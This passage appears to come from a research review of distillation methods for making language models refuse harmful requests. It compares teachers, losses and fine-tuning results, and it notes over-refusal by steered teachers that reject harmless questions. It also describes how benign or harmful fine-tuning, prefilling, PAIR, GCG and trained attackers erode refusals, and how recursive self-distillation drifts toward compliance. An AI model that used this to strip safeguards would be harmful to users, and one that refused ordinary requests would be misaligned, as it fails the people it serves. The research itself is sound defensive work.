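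Censorship may also be harder to pass on than a general attitude to risk, because it appears only on certain topics. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's text inherited little of its tendency to refuse when a trigger appeared, although students trained to match the teacher's probabilities could inherit much more. CTGT's result is reassuring for a company that wants a small finance model, but it is much weaker evidence about a general assistant trained on thousands of a teacher's answers, some of which would probably touch on politics.

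## A safe but less capable teacher

Some teachers refuse harmful requests reliably but are poor at almost everything else. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, asked whether a more capable student could learn such a teacher's safety without its incompetence. They also checked whether the safety survived later training on school mathematics.

### How the teacher became safe

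Developers usually add safety near the end of training, but the teacher in this study, SafeLM-1.7B, learned it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. To make its training data, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025, *Safety Pretraining*) scored web documents for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful ones to explain the risks. In one example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The most harmful documents became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and says why, and then articles with a moral lesson.

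Removing harmful documents from the pretraining data was not enough to keep models safe after later fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues gave several models ordinary safety training and then fine-tuned them on mathematics. Afterwards, a model pretrained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and one pretrained on only the safest documents complied with 43.8%. Adding the rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining data lowered compliance to 20.0%.

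After ordinary safety training, SafeLM averages 27.4% on four tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, where guessing would score about 24%. SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same architecture but ordinary pretraining, averages 48.0% after the same safety training. Shang and colleagues suggest that safety pretraining may reduce general ability.

The teacher is probably not weak because of its safety data, and is more likely weak because it had less training. Maini and colleagues pretrained a comparison model on unfiltered data, and it averaged 27.7% on the same four tests, compared with 28.5% for their model with the safety data. SafeLM was trained on 600 billion tokens, according to its model card, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, while the ordinary model was trained on about 11 trillion, according to *SmolLM2* (2025).

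### Two losses for one student

The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, before any safety training. Shang and colleagues trained it on two losses at once:

$$L = 0.7\,L_{\text{safety}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{utility}}$$

For the safety loss, the student writes continuations of up to 256 tokens for prompts from the teacher's safety data, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position. The loss is the reverse KL over the student's 16 most probable tokens. The offline version uses the teacher's continuations and forward KL instead.

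The version of SafeLM used as the teacher had learned only to continue text, so it could not teach the student to follow instructions. To keep the student useful, the utility loss trains it to imitate stored responses from three public datasets. One contains ordinary conversations, but the other two contain safety examples, so this loss also teaches the student to refuse.

Shang and colleagues compared the distilled students with one that had only ordinary safety training. They also trained a student on-policy with a teacher made safe by ordinary safety training. If only practice on safety prompts mattered, that student should have done as well as SafeLM's.

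### What later fine-tuning revealed

Many people who download an open model fine-tune it, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. To test for this, Shang and colleagues fine-tuned each model for one pass through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured attack success on four sets of harmful requests before and after. The scores for general tasks come from before the fine-tuning.

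| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with ordinary safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Student, on-policy from an ordinary safe teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |
| Student, offline from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Student, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

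SafeLM's two students looked equally safe before fine-tuning. Their percentages correspond to 2 harmful responses from the on-policy student and 4 from the offline one, out of about 990 requests. After fine-tuning, the counts were 35 and 108. A developer who tested the students only right after distillation would have had no reason to prefer either.

The offline student was about as vulnerable as the student with ordinary safety training, which gave 99 harmful responses. So offline distillation passed on the teacher's refusals, but not their resistance to further training. The on-policy student kept much more of that resistance, though still less than SafeLM.

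Shang and colleagues do not report how much these results vary between training runs, and the variation can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model several times on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, the resulting models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. A difference of that size could account for most of the gap between SafeLM's two students, although the on-policy student did better on all four sets of requests.

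Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that harmful responses generally became more common during the first one or two passes of fine-tuning and less common later. Testing the students after a single pass may therefore show them near their least safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also argue that researchers should compare safety alongside performance on the task the model is learning. Shang and colleagues do not report how much mathematics each student learned from the fine-tuning. If the on-policy student learned less, that could partly explain why it stayed safer.

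### Correcting harmful text midway

Shang and colleagues explain the on-policy advantage by looking at individual words. They had the original student continue harmful prompts and found the positions where it wrote a harmful word. They measured how each kind of training changed the probability of that word at the same position. The probability fell almost as much with on-policy distillation as it did in SafeLM, and much less with offline distillation. Ordinary safety training had little effect. They argue that offline distillation covers only text the teacher tends to write, so it can miss the unsafe situations the student gets into.

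The chart supporting this explanation shows only five words, all chosen because SafeLM and the on-policy student both strongly suppress them. This selection favours on-policy distillation.

After 250 updates of on-policy training, the student was asked for tools that collect email addresses from websites. It apologised but then offered information about popular tools. SafeLM would be unlikely to write that response, so an offline student would rarely, if ever, train on a prefix like it. On-policy distillation lets the teacher correct the student just as it starts to comply. After 1,000 updates, the student refused the same request without naming any tools.

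This also suggests why the ordinary safe teacher's student did so badly. Maini and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so such a teacher might give poor guidance once the student has started a harmful answer. Safety pretraining appears to change more than those first tokens. When Maini and colleagues asked models without any later safety training to complete harmful text, the safety-pretrained model did so 11% of the time, compared with 44% for the ordinarily pretrained one.

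If fine-tuning on mathematics mainly weakens the habit of opening with a refusal, a student that has also learned to stop partway through a harmful answer still has that second safeguard. Shang and colleagues did not test this directly.

The two versions of distillation also used different KL directions, so we can't attribute the result to student-written text alone. Suppose the student gives a harmful word a probability of 0.60, the teacher gives it 0.05, and only one other word is possible. Reverse KL pushes the harmful word's logit down with a gradient of magnitude 0.80, compared with 0.55 for forward KL. Some of the on-policy advantage could therefore come from the loss.

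### Why the student kept its abilities

Distillation moves a student toward its teacher on the text that training covers. The safety prompts required few of the skills that the general tests measure, so the student had few chances to copy SafeLM's mistakes. The student scored 30.7% on GSM8K before the later fine-tuning, while SafeLM scored 5.3%. A developer who used SafeLM to correct the student's mathematics would probably get a much worse result.

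The utility loss helped but was not essential. When Shang and colleagues removed it for a Llama student with 3 billion parameters, the average on general tasks fell from 51.1% to 47.4%, still far above SafeLM's 27.4%. Without it, fine-tuning raised attack success by 13.5 points instead of 9.9, perhaps because the utility loss includes safety examples. The general tasks do not measure whether the student refuses harmless requests, so it could have become over-cautious without scoring lower.

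In another experiment, Shang and colleagues wanted the student to copy its teacher's lack of hazardous biology knowledge. The teacher was Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers had removed hazardous biology from its pretraining data. Shang's team used biology prompts to distill it into Zephyr-7B, which had learned that material. They compared the result with a version of Zephyr that had gone through unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training.

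| Model | Hazardous biology, before fine-tuning | Hazardous biology, after | GSM8K, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance | 24.6% | 25.2% | 10.6% |
| Zephyr, distilled | 31.3% | 32.0% | 17.9% |
| Zephyr, after unlearning | 28.1% | 36.3% | 32.5% |

When fine-tuned on mathematics, the distilled student recovered almost no biology knowledge, while the unlearned version recovered a good deal. But the distilled student was also much worse at mathematics than the unlearned one, even though its distillation prompts were about biology. Some of the teacher's general weakness may have passed to the student, so using a narrow set of prompts does not guarantee that a student learns only what the developer wants.

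### Where the protection weakens

SafeLM's safety transferred less well to larger students from another model family. The table compares two Llama students that learned from SafeLM on-policy with the same models given only ordinary safety training.

| Student | Training | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary safety training | 0.55% | 18.74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | On-policy from SafeLM | 1.70% | 11.57% |
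| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary safety training | 0.47% | 16.66% |
| Llama-3-8B | On-policy from SafeLM | 0.44% | 11.86% |

The distilled students were still safer after fine-tuning, but they gave harmful responses about twice as often as the SmolLM2 student. Shang and colleagues did not train any Llama students offline, so the evidence that on-policy distillation works better than offline distillation comes only from the SmolLM2 student.

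The Llama models have a different tokenizer from SafeLM, so the program lines up matching chunks of text, much as Tang and Yen's did for Granite. A cruder method pairs tokens by position and compares only their sorted probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "sure" 0.1, and the student reverses them. Both sorted lists are 0.9 and 0.1, so the loss is zero even though the models would respond in opposite ways. The 3-billion-parameter student trained with the cruder method had an attack success rate of 23.58% after fine-tuning, worse than with ordinary safety training.

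Harmful fine-tuning data also weakened the protection. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with unsafe questions and answers, then tested the SmolLM2 students on 500 harmful questions from the same source. With no harmful data, attack success was 21.4% for the on-policy student and 38.4% for the student with ordinary safety training. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%. At 20% and above, the two students were about equally unsafe. Attack success against SafeLM with ordinary safety training was only 23.2% at 20% harmful data and 40.8% at 40%, so the on-policy student had not learned all of its teacher's resistance.

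Few safety-pretrained models are available, and SafeLM was the only safety teacher in the study, so a different one might give different results. SafeLM handles only text, but it also helped a model that takes images as input. Fine-tuning on science questions raised attack success from zero to 8.8% for the distilled model and to 33.3% for one with ordinary safety training. Developers trying the method also need suitable prompts, which in this study came from the teacher's pretraining data.

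### Copying refusals from a stronger model

Training on the answers of a safe and capable teacher can still make a student less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, used behaviour cloning to teach open models to refuse as OpenAI's o1-mini did. The teacher answered 28,190 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages, and the students trained on its answers for two passes. On a separate test set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages, the attack success rate against o1-mini was 3.1%.

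| Student | Before | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all the answers made Gemma and Qwen less safe, consistently across random seeds. Llama became slightly less safe, but the change was not statistically significant. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

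Zhang and colleagues partly blame what they call boundary answers, which engage with a sensitive request while trying to stay harmless. Examples include discussions of controversial history and careful replies to unsafe role-play. Another language model classified about a third of o1-mini's answers as boundary answers. Writing a boundary answer safely takes judgement about what to leave out. The student is trained only on the finished answer, so it may learn to engage with such requests without learning where to stop.

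Training on simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before training, and roughly halved Gemma's attack success rate compared with training on all the answers. This supports the explanation, but simple refusals made up only 57% of the data, so these students also had less training. Removing the same number of answers at random would have shown whether the type of answer mattered.

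The students also got worse at mathematics. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after fine-tuning on all the answers, and to 61.5% after fine-tuning on simple refusals only. Cleaner data improved safety but did not prevent fine-tuning from harming other abilities.

### Losing refusals on harmless tasks

Distillation can weaken a student's refusals even when none of the training data concern safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into smaller ones that already refused many harmful requests. They used about 11,400 ordinary instructions, such as asking which percussion instruments are easy to learn. Half of the loss came from imitating reference answers, and half from forward KL to the teacher.

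They also varied the format of the training text, using either a chat template, which shows where each speaker's turn begins with special markers, or a plain format, which labels the instruction and the response in ordinary words. They tested every student in its chat template on four sets of harmful requests, and the table gives the attack success rates for two of those sets.

| Student | Harmful requests | Before | Distilled, plain format | Distilled, chat template | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat template |
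|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Distillation in the chat template raised attack success in every row, while distillation in the plain format usually did much less harm. The plain format also changed the models' internal activations less. Budathoki and colleagues measured each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The cosine similarity with the original direction was at least 0.97 after training in the plain format, but between 0.53 and 0.75 after training in the chat template.

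In several rows, fine-tuning without a teacher did about as much damage as distillation, so the teacher was not always the cause. But the teachers may have contributed, since Budathoki and colleagues list them as fine-tuned models. In a separate test, fine-tuning the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in the chat template raised its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. If fine-tuning also made the teachers refuse less often, their students could have learned this from them.

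That would fit another of their results. In tests with Llama and Gemma, attack success rose by at most 2.3 points when only the teacher or only the student used the chat template, and by as much as 35.3 points when both did. Budathoki and colleagues call the student's format the main cause, but most of the damage appeared only when the two formats matched.

Reverse KL reduced the damage in some cases but did not prevent it. With the chat template, Gemma scored 16.0% on SORRY-Bench before distillation, 41.3% after distillation with reverse KL, and 51.4% with forward KL. Changing the direction of the KL is therefore unlikely to protect a student's refusals by itself.

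Student-written text may offer more protection. Fraser and colleagues had a small Llama model answer the questions in two harmless datasets, then fine-tuned it on those answers. Its refusals weakened far less than when it trained on human-written answers to the same questions, and on one dataset they improved after the first pass.

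## A model taught by a safety-prompted copy of itself

Many models refuse harmful requests more often when an instruction tells them to. The instruction works only while it is in the prompt, so developers would like the model to behave the same way without it. In self-distillation for safety, the model with the instruction is the teacher and the same model without it is the student. The developer doesn't need a safer model to copy, and the teacher and student start with the same weights and vocabulary. The teacher's weakness is that the instruction is its only advantage over the student.

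### Turning an instruction into a teacher

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPSA, a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the model. The safety tax is the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training. The student answers a prompt with no added instruction, and the teacher scores that answer given the same prompt with an instruction in front of it. For a harmful prompt, the instruction allows only a brief refusal and rules out partial or "educational" answers. For a harmless prompt, it requires a full answer and forbids refusing.

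If $q$ is the request, $c$ the instruction and $\pi_0$ the frozen model, the loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S(\cdot\mid q)}\sum_t \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(T_t\,\|\,S_t)+\mathrm{KL}(S_t\,\|\,T_t)\big],$$

where $T_t=\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,q,y_{<t})$ and $S_t=\pi_S(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})$. Someone has to label each training prompt as harmful or harmless, since the label determines the instruction. The student never gets the label, so it has to learn to tell the two kinds of request apart.

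If the instruction changes nothing, $T_t$ and $S_t$ start out equal and the student has nothing to learn. Fu and colleagues therefore choose the instruction by its teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 harmful requests unsafely, and an instruction makes 45 of those answers safe. The flip rate is 45%, and the highest possible rate for this model is 60%. A low flip rate can therefore mean that the instruction is weak or that the model was already fairly safe.

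GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions, and Fu and colleagues trained students with three of them. The weakest was a one-sentence instruction never to comply with harmful prompts, and the strongest was the refusal instruction described above. The table gives results for two of the three models, averaged over several small training sets.

| Model | Flip rate | Harmful responses after training (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (WildBenign) |
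|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0% | 73.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.3% | 11.4% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 77.5% | 5.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.0% | 41.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.0% | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.3% | 9.3% | 19.0% |

Instructions with higher flip rates produced safer students. Part of this could be tuning to HarmBench, which was also used to measure the flip rates, but harmful responses on a separate test, StrongReject, fell in the same order. The two stronger instructions also raised refusals of harmless requests a good deal, according to Fu and colleagues' figures, although they say these refusals did not rise with the flip rate.

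### OPSA against offline fine-tuning

The offline method in the comparison, ThinkSafe, also uses the model as its own teacher. For harmful prompts, the model is instructed to refuse, a safety classifier removes any unsafe responses, and the student trains on the rest by behaviour cloning. For harmless prompts, the student trains on the model's ordinary answers. Both methods used the same pool of prompts, the same learning rate and full fine-tuning. The table gives averages over three tests of harmful requests, two of harmless requests, and five of mathematics, science and programming.

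| Model | Harmful responses: before / offline / OPSA | Harmless refused: offline / OPSA | Reasoning: before / offline / OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4% | 14.8 / 6.4% | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9% | 4.6 / 11.9% | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9% | 8.1 / 6.2% | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3% | 13.9 / 6.3% | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9% |
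| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8% | 8.0 / 4.1% | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8% |

OPSA students scored higher on reasoning than offline students in all five cases, by 3.0 points on average. More than half of that gain came from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. On grade-school mathematics, the average gain was only 0.9 points.

Fu and colleagues credit the improvement to training on the student's own text, but the two methods differ in other ways. OPSA students learn from the teacher's full probabilities, while offline students learn only from the tokens it wrote. Askin and colleagues found that this difference alone greatly increased what students picked up from misaligned teachers. OPSA's teacher is also instructed not to refuse harmless requests, and ThinkSafe has no equivalent instruction, which could explain why OPSA students usually refused fewer of them. A fairer comparison would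 have trained the offline student on the full probabilities of a teacher given both instructions.

A second team, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), ran the released code for both methods on three models in *EOPSA*. They reproduced the safety gain but not the advantages in reasoning and helpfulness. OPSA students handled harmful requests safely 4 to 23 points more often than the other method's students, but also refused harmless ones 4 to 8 points more often. Reasoning scores differed by less than a point.

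OPSA did especially well against prefilling, an attack that forces the model to begin its reasoning with words of agreement. The attack succeeded 14.3% of the time against the offline R1-Distill-1.5B student, 3.6% of the time against the OPSA student, and never against the two larger Qwen students. This fits with the training signal being strongest near the start of a response. On 500 responses to harmful prompts, the gap between the instructed and uninstructed copies of Qwen3-0.6B peaked within the first ten tokens, especially at openers such as "Sure" and "Here".

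Other attacks gave mixed results. For three of the five models, the OPSA student did worse than the offline one against PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request. Liu and colleagues also tried GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model open with agreement. The offline Qwen3-4B student resisted 88% of these attacks and the OPSA student 63%. Training a student on its own openings does not seem to protect it from every attack that targets those openings.

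### A teacher that refuses almost everything

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by adding a model's refusal direction to its activations at every token. They found this direction using 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts. The teacher answered almost no harmful requests, but it also had faults a developer wouldn't want to copy: it refused to identify Larry Page and described cleaning a showerhead as unsafe.

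A steered teacher at least gives a strong signal. In Li and colleagues' experiments, steering cut Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate from 4.59% to zero, while a general instruction never to produce harmful content only lowered it to 4.46%.

The student wrote its own answers to 100 harmful prompts, and the loss covered only 50 tokens of the vocabulary. To choose them, Li and colleagues had the teacher write refusals to harmless requests and looked at the first five to seven tokens of each. At every position, the 200 tokens whose probability the steering had raised most, in relative terms, each received a vote. The 50 tokens with the most votes formed the set $V$. Counting only the first token of each refusal mostly picked out words such as "Sorry", while longer stretches added words such as "illegal" and "harmful". The loss at each position is

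$$\sum_{v\in V}\pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}.$$

This loss is reverse KL with most of its terms missing, so matching the teacher no longer minimizes it. Each remaining term is lowest when $\log(\pi_S(v)/\pi_T(v))+1=0$, which gives $\pi_S(v)=\pi_T(v)/e$. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.90, the loss stops raising the student's probability at about 0.33. Even a perfectly trained student would therefore give these words a lower probability than its teacher does.

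The table gives average attack success rates on seven tests, along with refusals of 805 harmless instructions from AlpacaEval.

| Model | Attack success: before / student / teacher | Harmless refused: before / student / teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 / 0.91 / 0.07% | 2.2 / 4.0 / 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 / 1.48 / 0.00% | 1.4 / 2.7 / 96.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 / 4.06 / 0.00% | 2.1 / 2.2 / 100% |
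| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 / 3.54 / 0.00% | 1.6 / 1.2 / 100% |

None of the students came close to refusing everything, as the teacher did. But the Llama students had learned little from their teachers. Llama-3-8B closed only about 6% of the gap in attack success, so it unsurprisingly still answered harmless questions. The two Qwen students closed about 70% of the gap, and their refusals of harmless instructions nearly doubled, though from a very low level. Li and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for the Llama models, which may explain the difference.

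Li and colleagues credit training on only selected tokens with preserving the students' other abilities. Training on the whole vocabulary instead lowered the average score on a mathematics test and a programming test by 0.4 to 3.9 points. Safety also depends on which tokens are selected. When they selected tokens using text from the unsteered Llama-3-8B, the set filled up with line breaks, and attack success on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

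These tests don't show what kept the students from refusing harmless requests, because Li and colleagues didn't measure such refusals for the version trained on the whole vocabulary. They also didn't train a student offline, so the benefit of student-written text is unknown too. A simpler explanation is that the students trained only on harmful prompts. They never practised on the harmless requests that the teacher would have refused, and they could already tell most of those from harmful ones. Training students with and without harmless prompts, on each kind of text and with each set of tokens, would test the three explanations separately.

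The test of harmless requests was also fairly easy, because AlpacaEval contains ordinary instructions rather than harmless requests that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest and OKTest. Liu and colleagues' loss also covers only harmful prompts, and their students refused 6% to 15% of the requests in those two harder tests.

### Ignoring a misleading prompt

In OPSA, the teacher's prompt contains extra text. Extra text can also go in the student's prompt, if the student should learn to ignore it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request.

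For sycophancy, the student answers a multiple-choice question in which the user has suggested a wrong answer. The teacher, a frozen copy of the student, sees the question without the suggestion and scores the student's response. For jailbreaks, the student might get a request for a phishing script presented as a film scene, while the teacher gets the plain request, which it would normally refuse. In the offline version, the teacher answers the clean prompt once, and cloning trains the student to give that answer to the misleading prompt.

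Across three models, the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with offline training and to 8.1% with on-policy training. Some of those answers are mistakes the models would have made without the suggestion. The suggestion itself made the wrong answer 9.7 percentage points more common before training, 5.5 points after offline training and 2.4 points after on-policy training, so on-policy training removed about three-quarters of the effect.

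Han and colleagues tested the students against jailbreaks, first with a fixed set of disguised requests and then with an attacker they trained against each student. The attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests for which an attack succeeded.

| Model | Fixed attacks: before / offline / on-policy | Trained attacker: before / offline / on-policy |
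|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6 / 0.0 / 0.0% | 95 / 16.9 / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 / 4.1 / 0.0% | 100 / 12.0 / 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2 / 0.0 / 1.1% | 94 / 0.0 / 0.0% |

The trained attacker succeeded on 14 and 10 requests against the offline Qwen students, compared with none and one against the on-policy students. The two methods differed little under the fixed attacks, so a developer who tested only known jailbreaks would have missed this gap.

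The offline gpt-oss student's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because jailbreak training had ruined the model.

| Model | Test | Before | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Following instructions (IFEval) | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Science (GPQA) | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
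| gpt-oss-20b | Following instructions (IFEval) | 74.1% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

On-policy training did less damage in these cases, but "minimal degradation" understates the student's loss of more than 21 points in mathematics.

The training settings also favoured the on-policy students. For jailbreaks, the offline learning rate was ten times higher, and Piskorz and colleagues found that a higher learning rate can damage unrelated abilities regardless of which model wrote the training text. The on-policy Qwen3-4B student trained on 14,400 fresh responses, while its offline counterpart trained on the same 100 stored responses five times. The offline students might have done better with a lower learning rate and more varied responses.

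### When the safety signal fades

The flip rate measures what the teacher does from the start of a response, but during training the teacher has to judge responses that the student has already begun. Liu and colleagues measure how the teacher handles these with the teacher rescue rate. The student writes the first part of a response to a harmful request, the instructed teacher finishes it, and a classifier checks whether the result is safe. Early in training, the rescue rate drops sharply as the student's part gets longer. The mathematics teachers described earlier similarly tended to continue a student's mistake.

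Stopping every response early would avoid the problem but give the student less practice. Liu and colleagues had the student finish safe responses that the teacher had started, and found that longer safe openings made the rest more likely to be safe. Their method, EOPSA, therefore limits responses to 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens, using the longest limit at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of them. It checks again every 50 updates. In one run, the limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens at the first check because the student's own openings had become safer.

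An instruction to refuse also changes a model's wording in many ways unrelated to safety, and EOPSA tries to filter these out. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence between teacher and student, and roughly half of these tokens' divergence came from harmless differences such as punctuation or a choice between synonyms. EOPSA compares the most probable next token under each model and trains only where the teacher's choice would turn the response in a different direction. Examples are "But" where the student would write "The", "check" where it would write "make", and words such as "illegal". With this filter, EOPSA trains on about 7 tokens per response instead of 654.

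The table shows the effect of each repair on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8% |
| All tokens, long responses | 83.5% | 6.8% | 60.5% |
| All tokens, adaptive length | 86.1% | 6.8% | 60.5% |
| Selected tokens, long responses | 89.2% | 7.4% | 61.2% |
| Selected tokens, adaptive length | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7% |

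Selecting tokens helped more than limiting response length, and the gain did not come simply from training on fewer tokens. With responses capped at 128 tokens, training on a random 2% of positions gave a safety score of 80.4%, the 2% with the largest KL divergence gave 85.3%, and EOPSA's selection gave 90.0%.

EOPSA's selection of positions in a response improved safety and slightly improved reasoning, but by itself it did not reduce refusals of harmless requests. This makes it less likely that SafeSteer's choice of tokens is what stopped its students from refusing everything. However, SafeSteer selects words in the vocabulary rather than positions, so its selection could have a different effect.

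Constitutional on-policy safe distillation (COPSD), a 2026 method from Wen and colleagues, guides the teacher with written principles. It deals with a related problem, the entanglement of safety with expressiveness. OPSA's instruction shows how this could happen, because it asks for a refusal that is both firm and brief. The loss rewards the student for copying both qualities, although only firmness has to do with safety. Token filtering removes some of the unwanted style afterward, but a better instruction might prevent it.

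### Drift and recovery

A model can lose abilities even when it trains only on its own ordinary answers. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on stored samples of its own output, the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. This is surprising because the model already matched the source of the data perfectly.

However, the stored data are only a sample. Suppose a model gives each of two openings a probability of 0.50, and one of them happens to appear in 53 of 100 stored answers. Cloning pushes the model towards 0.53. The stored answers then no longer come from the current model, and further passes over them don't bring it back. In on-policy distillation from a frozen copy, every token's reward is exactly zero while the two models agree, and if the student drifts, the reward pushes it back towards the copy.

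This may partly explain why ThinkSafe students, which also trained on their model's stored answers, lost some reasoning ability in Fu and colleagues' tests. The next section covers further problems that arise when such training is repeated.

Thinking Machines Lab also used a frozen copy to restore behaviour that a model had lost. The lab trained Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents, mixed with chat answers that the original model had written. This training raised the model's score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, using ordinary chat prompts, then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

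A developer could try the same method when new training has weakened a model's refusals. The lab did not test refusals, but Askin and colleagues used aligned teachers to reverse much worse damage in a similar way. The training prompts would have to include harmful requests, or the student might never encounter the situations where its behavior had changed.

### How far the prompted copy limits the student

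Han and colleagues say their training signal is limited by how the teacher behaves with the better prompt. If no prompt makes the model behave well, the student has no good behavior to learn from. OPSA's weakest instruction came close to this case. It flipped 11% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers, and the trained student still responded harmfully to 73% of HarmBench requests.

A student can still score higher on safety than the prompted copy that teaches it. Liu and colleagues report that the safety gain of EOPSA students was 137% of the gain from the instruction alone for Qwen3-1.7B, and 103% for Qwen3-4B. They think the students did better because the token filter left out the teacher's hesitations. But if those percentages refer to the same four safety tests as the table above, the instructed Qwen3-1.7B scored only about 81%, and even the student trained on all tokens, without the filter, did slightly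 better. Another possible reason is that training combines lessons from many prompts, so a student that learns to refuse the requests its teacher refuses may also start refusing similar ones that the teacher answers.

Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the teacher with the current student every 100 updates. Without the two repairs, this raised the safety score from 83.5% to 91.6% but lowered the reasoning score from 60.5% to 55.4%.

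The stricter limit is what the model can recognise as harmful. An instruction to refuse harmful requests doesn't help with dangers the model doesn't know about, and an instruction to refuse a particular request teaches the student only that someone labelled it harmful. If the prompted copy still treats a kind of harm as acceptable, it assigns the same probabilities as the student, so the loss at those tokens is zero.

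## Repeated self-distillation and the loss of refusals

The safety methods in the previous section mostly used a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. In recursive self-distillation, each updated student becomes the next teacher, so errors can build up over rounds of training as well as within a response. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained two models this way on their own answers to harmful requests. The teacher's only extra information was a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent". Both models refused most harmful requests at first, but they complied with more as training went on, and in some runs with nearly all of them by the end.

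### A teacher that changes with every update

The models were Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, a Microsoft model of the same size. Training used 20 harmful requests, which the initial models refused or answered safely. Each update has four steps:

1. The current model writes one answer to one request, $x$.
2. It computes its next-token probabilities along that answer twice, with the cue $f$ in its context (the teacher) and without it (the student).
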